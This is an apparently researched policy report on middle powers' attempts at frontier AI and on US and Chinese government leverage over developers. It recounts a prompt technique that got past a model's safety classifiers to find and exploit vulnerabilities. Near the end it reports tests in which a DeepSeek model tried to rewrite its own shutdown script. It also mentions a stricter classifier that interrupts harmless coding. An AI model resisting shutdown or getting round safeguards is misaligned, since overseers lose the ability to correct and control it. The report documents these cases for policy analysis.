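Among the countries trying to join the frontier builders, South Korea has made the most progress. In June 2025 it launched a competition in which five teams would develop AI models, with a target of at least 95% of the performance of the leading models. In August 2026 it assessed models from four teams, all of which scored above 31 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of AI benchmarks. The best, Motif 3, scored 47. The science ministry said this score ranked Motif 3 tenth in the world and first outside the United States and China, according to Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*. The ministry then eliminated the model's developer, the start-up Motif Technologies, because the judges gave more weight to practical use.

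These results are impressive for a small budget. Each remaining team gets about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips for the second half of the year. If each chip performs 2 × 10^15 operations per second, a team running all of them at full speed for six months would perform about 3 × 10^25 operations, less than a third of California's threshold for a frontier model.

But the leading developers kept improving their models. Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos in April, and *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that the South Korean government came to accept that its 95% target had become harder to reach. The government's response is a new frontier project that will buy 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and aim to match the leading Chinese open models. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University pointed out that the first programme had also set out to build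 a frontier model, and that "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different".

If each Rubin chip does the work of ten H100s, the new cluster would equal about 100,000 H100s, which is what OpenAI had at the end of 2023. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations per second, so at full rated speed the cluster could pass California's threshold of 10^26 operations in about 12 days. South Korea could soon have a model that counts as frontier under Californian law but is still well behind the best.

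Japan's programme is too new to judge. Its consortium company, Noetra, began full-scale research in July 2026 and will at first rent compute from Japanese providers. It plans to have about 27,500 Rubin chips of its own in June 2028, according to NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026). On the same assumption as before, that is fewer than OpenAI had at the end of 2024. The programme takes Japan further towards building AI than Chatham House's description in March suggested, but Noetra's models are mainly for robots and other machines, a different kind of AI from OpenAI's.

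France and Canada rely on private companies, Mistral and Cohere, whose models are still estimated to fall below California's compute threshold. Brookings reports that Mistral has expanded into hosting other companies' models and selling computing capacity, and that it increasingly depends on Nvidia for hardware and on Microsoft for finance and customers. Mistral still develops models, but its business is starting to look more like a cloud provider's.

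*Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Joshi, 2026), describes an agreement between India and the UAE to put an 8-exaflop supercomputer in India. The UAE will pay for it, the American company Cerebras is a partner, and Indian rules will govern the data. If "exaflop" means the same as in Britain's figures, the machine would need nearly five months at full speed to reach 10^26 operations. Joshi concludes that complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most countries and recommends managing dependence instead. The deal gives India more control over where its data goes, but both governments still need American chips.

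### Can a middle power catch up?

Leicht argues that middle powers need frontier AI but cannot build it. The race depends on data centres that companies commissioned years ago, and even the most ambitious middle-power projects would at best match the capacity America had a year earlier. OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year, so a country that only doubles its compute each year falls further behind. Some governments hope a new training method will make huge clusters unnecessary, but Leicht argues that the search for one also benefits from scale, and that the leading developers have repeatedly introduced new methods without losing their lead.

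Leicht also worries that a national project "fails extraordinarily slowly", because ministers who have spent a few hundred million on it would rather wait another year than admit defeat. In the meantime they may push public bodies and companies to use a worse product. South Korea only partly fits this description. It reconsidered its programme after little more than a year, but kept it and added a much larger one.

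China is the best evidence against giving up, because its experience suggests that following the leaders closely is much cheaper than leading. Its six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. Epoch also estimates that some 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents made up a third of China's compute at the end of 2025, which implies a total of perhaps 2 million, little more than OpenAI had. Yet Chinese companies make the open models that South Korea now wants to match. Even so, 2 million is about twenty times the size of South Korea's planned cluster and about seven times the size of Japan's.

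Abecassis and colleagues want more countries to build frontier AI, but they think mid-sized economies probably cannot do it independently. They propose that several countries build it together, which raises different problems. Realistically, a mid-sized economy acting alone could build a good second-tier model at best.

### What a second-tier model buys

One benefit of building a second-tier model is that a country gains people who know how to train large models. Nam (2026) reports in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* that an industry official credited South Korea's competition with "expanding the talent pool". Such people could work for a safety institute and would know which questions to ask a foreign developer. But Britain has staffed AISI under an adoption-led strategy, so a national model is at most one way to get them.

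Building frontier AI also gives the government a developer it can regulate under its own law. South Korea plans to take equity in its frontier project as well, possibly through a special company, so the state could influence training and release as a part-owner. It could then try out strict testing rules and show that they are affordable, though OpenAI and Anthropic would not have to follow its example.

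The third benefit is a fallback if a foreign government or company cuts off access. In that role, a domestic model has to compete with models that anyone can download. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) cites Andrew Strait of AISI as saying in June 2026 that open-weight models may be only five to seven months behind the leading systems. A national model a year behind those systems would be worse than a free Chinese one. Strait spoke before GPT-6 Astra, so the lag may have changed.

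A government may still want a national champion because Chinese companies could stop publishing their best models, and regulators may refuse to allow Chinese software in a power grid or a hospital at any price. Leicht is sceptical of national champions but suggests that European allies might keep a developer such as Mistral as a shared fallback, provided that they don't protect it from competition.

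Brookings makes the strongest claim for domestic capacity, that it gives a country bargaining power. If a government threatens to stop using a foreign model unless its developer accepts outside testing, the threat is more believable when the government has an alternative. How much more believable depends on the frontier premium.

This argument is sound but incomplete. A fallback mostly makes it easier for a country to walk away, and does not give the developer more reason to keep that country as a customer. A company that earns little in South Korea can give up that market, however good the local alternative is. The government would also have to use its bargaining power on safety rather than on the lower prices or earlier access that its own businesses will request. The fallback may also depend on US cooperation. Brookings notes that Noetra's Nvidia chips leave it exposed to US jurisdiction,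 so in a serious dispute the US government could restrict both the fallback's supply of chips and access to the model it was meant to replace.

As far as the public record shows, none of the programmes described here has yet led a frontier developer to change a decision about training, testing or release. The programmes are young, and a developer might have made a concession privately. But it is also not obvious how building the world's tenth-best model would change what the makers of the best one do.

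### The cost of another competitor

A country that reached the frontier would have its own developer to control, but it would also add a competitor to the race. Developers under pressure from rivals have less time for testing and more to lose from a delay. If OpenAI shelves a model over safety concerns, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra, each additional rival makes it more likely that another developer will release a similar one.

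South Korea shows how such pressure spreads. Ryu Je-myung, a vice science minister, said the government and domestic companies agreed that Anthropic's Mythos model had moved the competition into a completely different phase. Partly because of that model, the government is planning a project many times larger than its last one. The ministry cited national security among its reasons, and a country that fears AI-powered cyberattacks has good reason to want strong defences. But other governments can use the same argument about South Korea to justify projects of their own.

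It is less clear that a newcomer would make the leaders hurry. OpenAI and Anthropic already compete fiercely. OpenAI recovered after Anthropic overtook it on quarterly revenue, helped by new models and what The Straits Times calls "aggressive price cuts". A newcomer in tenth place would hardly add to that competition, but one in second or third place might, especially if it published its models' weights, which no government could then withdraw.

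As the programme succeeds, the danger therefore grows along with the influence that would justify the programme. A government with a weak developer adds little to the race and has little influence over it. If the developer is strong, the government can order it to test more or to wait, but the order would not bind rivals abroad. The developer, and probably the government's own defence ministry, would then press the government to let the developer keep up.

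## What the US government can require of developers at home

The United States hosts the leading developers, but Congress has never given a federal agency the power to approve or block a frontier model. Federal officials have therefore relied on voluntary agreements, the government's position as a large customer and, since June 2026, export controls. Several states have passed their own laws.

The table lists these tools roughly in order of how much pressure each puts on a reluctant developer, from least to most.

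| Tool | What the government can ask for | What a developer risks by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | Early access to a model before release | No formal penalty |
| State laws | A published safety framework, incident reports and, in Illinois from 2028, audits | Fines |
| Procurement | Contract terms on how agencies may use a model | Loss of federal contracts and of some work for federal contractors |
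| Export controls | A licence before any foreign national uses a named model | Civil and criminal penalties |

### Voluntary testing

Anthropic and OpenAI have let CAISI test models before release since 2024, and in May 2026 many of the other leading developers agreed to do the same, according to the James Madison Institute. President Donald Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on June 2, added a second channel for early access. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", using a classified test of hacking ability. The developer of a covered model can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry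 had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The order limits the government's early access to 30 days, but the public could wait much longer. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order doesn't define a trusted partner or limit how long the partners can keep a model to themselves. The order also covers only cyber capabilities, so it wouldn't apply to a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking.

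The White House finished the framework by its August deadline but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wants the government to publish the framework, and that most open-source developers did not get a preview. In November, the administration declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite reaching an agreement with it in September (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

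### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 1, 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). OpenAI's third-quarter revenue averaged about $1 million every 13 minutes. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028.

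These laws mostly require developers to disclose their own choices. OpenAI already published its Preparedness Framework and a long technical report on GPT-6 Astra, so a duty to publish probably changed little about that release, though it makes it harder for a company to stop publishing later. Audits could matter more because an outsider would check the company's work, but none of these duties gives the government the power to hold back a model.

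The federal government may also take some of these powers away. Trump signed an order in December 2025 to curb state regulation of AI. Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* expected a Commerce Department list of "onerous" state laws to show which ones the administration would target. Members of both parties in Congress have worked on a draft that would temporarily override certain state AI laws, according to Pillsbury.

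### Three weeks in June

Ten days after the executive order, the administration used a much stronger tool. On June 9, Anthropic had released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity.

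The government was already familiar with Fable. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the US government, AISI and others spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat the model's safeguards before launch. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a person close to the company said the government had approved the release.

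Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, then found a way to prompt Fable that got around the safeguards. Fable identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the two sides' conflicting accounts of how serious the bypass was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said it could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic described it as a narrow trick that had turned up a handful of minor vulnerabilities, all already known.

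On the afternoon of June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company not to give two of its models to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, threatened civil and criminal penalties, and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it shut both models down worldwide that evening.

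Over the next two weeks, Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon to address the bypass. It trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers from CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

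The Commerce Department lifted its controls in two steps. On June 26, it let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to the company's foreign staff. In a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". On June 30, he withdrew the remaining controls, and Fable returned the next day. Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the time ensuring the model's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

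Anthropic also made promises about future models. When a model materially advances the frontier in an area relevant to national security, Anthropic will give government evaluators expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, and its technical staff will work alongside them. The company will also tell the government about significant bypasses of safeguards and set aside compute for government testing and research.

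OpenAI went through a milder version of the same thing. On June 26, it announced GPT-5.6 but, at the government's request, released it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI objected to making this process the default because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders. OpenAI assessed the model as below the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

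### Did the government change decisions, and for the better?

The government changed when and to whom the two companies released their models. According to officials, Anthropic had turned down a request to pause, and it restored Fable as soon as it could. Altman wrote publicly that the GPT-5.6 launch would be limited "instead of the open access launch we were planning on". Outsiders rarely get such direct evidence of what a company would otherwise have done.

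The order's effect on the safeguards is harder to judge. Anthropic regularly updates its classifiers and would probably have responded to Amazon's report at some point. But the company considered the reported behaviour routine defensive work, which its classifiers blocked only because it had deliberately made them overcautious. Without the order, it might have decided that a stricter classifier was not worth the annoyance to programmers. The order probably made the fix faster and stricter.

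Anthropic describes its commitments as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, and it had already worked with US government testers for nearly two years. The commitment to hand over safeguards as well as models looks like a useful addition, since the dispute was about Fable's safeguards. But earlier access would not have prevented the June episode, because the government had already tested Fable before release.

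It is doubtful that any of this made severe harm less likely. Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models, and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration exploit. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this result, but Amazon could easily contradict it, and Lutnick's letter offered no evidence against it. If Anthropic is right, attackers who could have used this bypass lost very little when Fable became unavailable.

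Defenders lost more under the directive. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiations, and that the directive took it away within days. Chatham House also warns that limits on foreign access shut out allied countries' safety institutes, weakening the shared evidence about what the models can do.

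The government has a reasonable case. Officials had a report from a credible company that the safeguards on a very capable hacking model had failed, and they could not immediately know how far the failure went. If the bypass had unlocked all of the model's abilities, two and a half weeks without Fable would have been a small loss by comparison. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that one official told Axios the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. That is a coherent reason for a short delay, and it fits the decision to let selected American organisations have Mythos first. It fits poorly with an order that initially took the model away from those organisations too.

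Critics suspected a political motive. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who was already in a dispute with Anthropic, celebrated the order and wrote that events had proved him right to throw the company out of "our building". The government also reportedly had no plans at the time to control other models with similar abilities. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, said in a House hearing that no other agencies had formally reviewed the action and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global (2026)).

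The restriction of GPT-5.6 two weeks later suggests that the quarrel was not the whole explanation. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, takes it to show that the government had not singled Anthropic out. But the government sent OpenAI a request before launch, while it sent Anthropic an order after launch and threatened prosecution. Anthropic's refusal to pause may explain some of that difference.

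### Licensing in practice

The administration denies that it licenses AI models, and the denial is formally accurate. Section 3(c) of the June 2 order rules out using the order to create a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model. Just Security adds that Trump could not lawfully have imposed a permit system without a statute authorising it.

However, the denial covers only the order. Ten days later, Commerce imposed a licence requirement on two named models under a different law. The Center for American Progress argues that the steps together created a licensing system, though no single one did, because every developer now knows what may happen if it refuses a "voluntary" request. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation raises the same concern. Its *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the result as a preapproval regime in which nobody, including the administration,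 knows what a company must do to pass.

This reading is largely right about June and July. Two of the three best-known American developers needed the government's agreement before they could offer their newest models to everyone. But the system lacked the published standard and appeal process of normal licensing. Because the government has kept the August framework secret, outsiders cannot tell whether officials now follow a fixed procedure.

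The missing standard matters for safety as well as fairness. If a developer knows which test its safeguards must pass, it can build them to pass before launch. A developer has as much reason to invest in good relations with officials as in better safeguards if those officials can change the requirement from month to month. Just Security expects large developers to prefer this arrangement because they have access to the White House and smaller rivals do not. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* is more hopeful and argues that a government benchmark for dangerous capabilities is what a workable mandatory system would need. Such a system would require this administration, or a later one, to show developers and the public how it uses the results.

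### Is using a model an export?

The legal basis for the June directive is uncertain. Export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). The Commerce Department can also tell a single company by letter that it needs a licence, effective immediately and without the public consultation that new rules usually require. It had used these "is informed" letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls their extension to AI models unprecedented.

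It is unclear whether a user who types a question into Fable receives any technology, because the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on servers that Anthropic controls. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that earlier Commerce rules weigh against treating access as an export, since they treat cloud computing as a service outside export control and do not count potential access alone as a release. Commerce relied on a rule about military intelligence users in a few countries, including China and Russia, to bar access by foreign nationals of every country.

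The government could reply that access to a frontier model can transfer some of its capabilities, because rival developers can train their own models on its answers, a practice called distillation. Rozenshtein adds that an answer that helps someone build a cyber weapon might count as controlled technology. He considers the legal framework plausible, at least on its face. But the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

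A court may never settle the question. The company Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, but Commerce withdrew the controls a week later. The controls' weak legal basis did little to reduce the government's leverage while they were in force. A frontier model may be the best on the market for only a few months, and a lawsuit can easily last longer. Anthropic also risked criminal penalties if it disobeyed, so it had good reason to comply first and negotiate afterwards.

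The directive's effect inside the United States also depended on this lack of screening. If developers learn to verify nationality reliably, the same order would leave a model on sale at home. Export controls would then give the government much less control over what its own citizens can use, but they would cut off other countries more precisely. Allied governments have been looking for guarantees against such a cutoff.

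### When the government pushes against safeguards

The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, has used its power as a customer to try to remove limits on how it can use a model. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. The company had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

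Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws the main events from the appeals court's opinion. In January 2026, Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24, he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to accept. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Contractors could no longer use Claude in their Pentagon work either.

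Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two separate laws. In August, a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). The majority found that the department had enough support for its view that keeping Claude in its systems posed a national security risk.

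On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without any sign of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse (2026) wrote on November 20 in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that he expected the court to agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

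The pressure did not get Anthropic to drop its two limits, and the company gave up the contract instead. Anthropic could afford the loss, because its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was nearly $17 billion and the whole contract was worth little more than a day's sales. The ban on contractors' use of Claude probably costs the company more, but procurement is still a weak tool against a developer with that many other customers.

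The pressure may have worked better on other developers. OpenAI signed a contract for classified work the day after the government moved against Anthropic, and the Center for American Progress argues that OpenAI noticed what had happened to its rival. On June 5, a national security directive required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology, according to Chatham House. A developer that wants federal business therefore has a reason not to propose such limits, and nobody outside the companies can count the safeguards that developers decided not to request.

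The Pentagon also has a serious argument that an elected government, rather than a company, should decide how the armed forces operate within the law. A supplier that can veto a military operation is a real risk. These points would have justified buying from another supplier, but they are a much weaker justification for restricting a company's products throughout the defence supply chain because the company refused to change its terms. The dispute shows that a host government relied on to improve safety may also be the customer with the strongest interest in removing a safeguard.

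### How far the tools reach into training

The June directive and the request over GPT-5.6 both concerned finished models, whose developers had already made their main decisions about training. Chatham House similarly observes that restrictions just before release do not slow the development of frontier models.

The June 2 order comes slightly closer to covering training, because a developer can ask the NSA whether a model still under development is likely to count as a covered frontier model. Asking is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out licensing for both development and release. President Joe Biden's 2023 order went further by requiring developers to notify the government about training runs above 10^26 operations, but it gave the government no power to stop a run. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office.

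Export controls can restrict which of a developer's own employees may use its models. Frontier developers employ many foreign researchers, and the June directive barred Anthropic's from using the company's newest models. Rozenshtein warns that a lasting ban could make it hard for American companies to recruit abroad and could exclude the people who would fix a model's problems. Such a ban could slow development, but it would select people by nationality, which has nothing to do with how dangerous a training run is.

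The threat of a blocked release may also influence what developers do before launch. In the month before Fable's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of staff working on its cyber safeguards by moving people from other teams. It was in regular contact with the government then, so fear of a block could have played a part. But the company had itself warned about the model's hacking abilities and had its own reasons to be careful. OpenAI's decision to pause training in August is also hard to attribute to government pressure, since the company had just had a security incident.

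Congress could go much further, because the developers' staff and headquarters are under US jurisdiction. The Center for American Progress wants a law that lets the government temporarily restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure and court review. It describes two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at parts of this. Two days before the June directive, Amodei called for mandatory testing by outside experts in four areas, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Loss of control and automated research can become dangerous inside a company before it releases anything, so tests for them would have to start during training or internal use.

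## What China's government can require of its own developers

China hosts several developers close to the frontier, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai, but its main published AI plan is about adoption. This makes it a useful test of whether a government's leverage over safety depends on having developers in its jurisdiction or on what its national strategy emphasises. Beijing should have a lot of leverage in the first case and little in the second.

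### A plan for adoption

The State Council (2025), China's cabinet, issued the AI Plus plan in August 2025 to speed up the use of AI in almost every industry and part of society. Its main targets are for the penetration rate of AI agents and "new-generation intelligent terminals", such as phones and computers with AI built in, to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to the Shanghai government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025). The plan also promotes research, compute and open-source AI, but has no comparable target for how capable Chinese models should become.

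The current five-year plan, for 2026 to 2030, has a similar emphasis. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), published in the Beijing organisation Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, examined all 30 of the plan's references to AI. The new plan is mostly about putting AI to productive use, whereas the previous one treated it mainly as a field of frontier research. Its one reference to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, is a cautious call for "exploring pathways". On safety, the government promises stronger algorithm registration, security assessments and emergency response. The only specific risks mentioned in the plan are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches.

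Beijing still cares about frontier AI. The same plan promises "extraordinary measures" to help China lead in AI, quantum technology and other fields, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). But the government's powers over developers come from separate rules, most of which predate both plans.

### Filing before release

Before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public, a company must file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and complete a security assessment. Rules on generative AI that took effect in August 2023 require this for services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. The company tests its own model and submits the results, and officials can try the model themselves before they register it.

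The tests mostly concern content. A 2024 standard from TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of people's rights, and unreliable answers in specialised fields such as medicine. The company must ask the model at least 1,000 questions about these risks, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. A model could fail for promoting terrorism, but nobody has to measure whether it can break into a company network or help someone make a pathogen. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) points out that safety and security are generally the same word in Mandarin. In English translation, a review of what a chatbot says about politics can therefore sound like a test for dangerous capabilities.

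The rules regulate training more than anything in American law does, because developers must screen their training data for illegal content. A much stricter early draft required all training data to comply with the government's information controls, which would have set Chinese companies back by months, according to The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*. The government never put that version into effect, so it was willing to regulate training but not to delay its companies that much.

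Later rules also focus on what users see. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated content (IAPP, *China releases AI Plus plan*). New rules on AI companions ban virtual partners for minors and require parental consent for users under 14 (AI Safety in China, *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*). Officials dropped some draft requirements that companies would have struggled to meet at scale.

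### Severe risks appear mostly in guidance

Chinese officials write about severe risks, but so far mainly in documents that developers are free to ignore. TC260 published an AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024, which Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes as a "toolbox" and not a new hard law. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern in the second version about the abuse of open-source models and about people losing control of AI. A third version followed in September 2026. That month, AI Safety in China reported that the internet regulator had flagged loss of control and biological risks.

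In July 2026, President Xi Jinping made his first known reference specifically to the loss of control of AI, according to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*. But DigiChina doubts that this means China's leaders worry about misaligned models the way safety researchers abroad do.

Standards may make some of this routine. TC260's priorities for 2026 include agent safety, guardrails and a system for grading the risks of AI applications, according to AI Safety in China. But standards can do little about frontier risks if they barely address them, and an earlier standard on responding to AI emergencies mentions those risks only briefly.

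Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), written after a visit to Shanghai's World AI Conference, concluded that Chinese frontier developers generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority. A binding requirement to test for dangerous capabilities could therefore change a lot, because developers who do what the rules require would start testing.

The nearest thing to such a rule is a proposal for export controls from October 16, 2026, covering 23 AI technologies. It would ban exports of AI technology that generates malware and restrict exports of tools that find software vulnerabilities. Because it covers only exports, a developer could still sell a model with these abilities in China. Foreigners could also still use such a model online. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites a social media account affiliated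 with the state broadcaster, which said that access through websites, apps and programming interfaces would not count as an export, but running the model on servers abroad would. In June, the US Commerce Department took nearly the opposite view when it required a licence for foreigners to use Anthropic's models.

### Decisions the state may have changed

Some interventions clearly worked but had little to do with safety. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) recounts that the authorities blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents. This shows that Beijing can overrule a company on a decision as major as who will own it.

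Officials have been more hesitant about releases. In July 2026 they talked with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The draft export controls followed three months later, but the commerce ministry said most AI technologies would remain exportable and promised simpler licensing for open-source ones.

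AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax then "won state approval" for global use of their models. MiniMax itself claimed less. It told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had completed the commerce ministry's export registration for several models, some of which it had yet to release, according to Yicai's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026). Its notice does not mention a safety test or any change to the models. Registration gives officials a point at which they could object, but there is no sign that they did.

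### Who decided to weaken Kimi?

On October 23, 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had removed hacking-related material from the model's training data and reinforcement learning environments. The model scored 81.0% on the company's test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, while a similar version without these measures scored 90.5%. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the new model was still better at hacking than its predecessor.

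There is no public evidence that any authority asked for this. Baptista reports only the company's explanation that it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The government had proposed its ban on exporting malware-generating AI a week earlier, but that was far too late to have prompted the change, because Moonshot must have changed the training data before it trained the model. Officials could have warned the company privately months before, or Moonshot could have guessed what was coming. On the available evidence, this was the company's decision, and the state at most influenced it indirectly.

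Z.ai also held back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model in August because of cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. It is unclear whether officials encouraged the delay. Z.ai had attended the July talks, which makes private pressure more plausible than in Moonshot's case. But the company also had commercial reasons to look responsible. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai presented the model as a benefit to defenders and said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws.

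DeepSeek has since adopted its own policy, published on December 3, which requires separate approvals for online service and for the release of weights. A model that is safe enough to host may therefore not be safe enough to publish. DeepSeek will compare each candidate with the strongest model already available to download and with the leading closed models, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

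Moonshot's aim and DeepSeek's comparison both measure a model against what other developers have already released, so the acceptable level of danger rises with every release by a rival. A government could set a fixed limit for all developers, but China's has not done so, at least not publicly.

### Testing by Chinese institutes

China has bodies that could check such a limit. One is CnAISDA, which describes itself as China's counterpart to foreign safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces it to a small group of scientists who became concerned about AI safety in the late 2010s. CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, does more of the known testing. In July 2025 it published results for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai). It rated nine as medium risk, three as low risk and one as "controllable", according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.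 CAICT recruits companies through an industry alliance and has anonymised most of its results, so it is hard for outsiders to learn whether a developer fixed anything afterwards.

Concordia AI publishes more, but it isn't a regulator. About a week before DeepSeek announced its policy, Concordia reported that a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's safeguards and in 12% with them. DeepSeek's policy draws on danger categories that Concordia helped to write, so Concordia evidently has some influence on the company. But as far as the public record shows, neither Concordia nor any state institute has stopped or delayed a release because of a dangerous capability.

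### After the weights are out

Concordia's result also shows why publishing weights matters to a host government. The safeguards that reduced the rate from 40% to 12% run on the provider's side, so anyone who downloads the model can use it without them.

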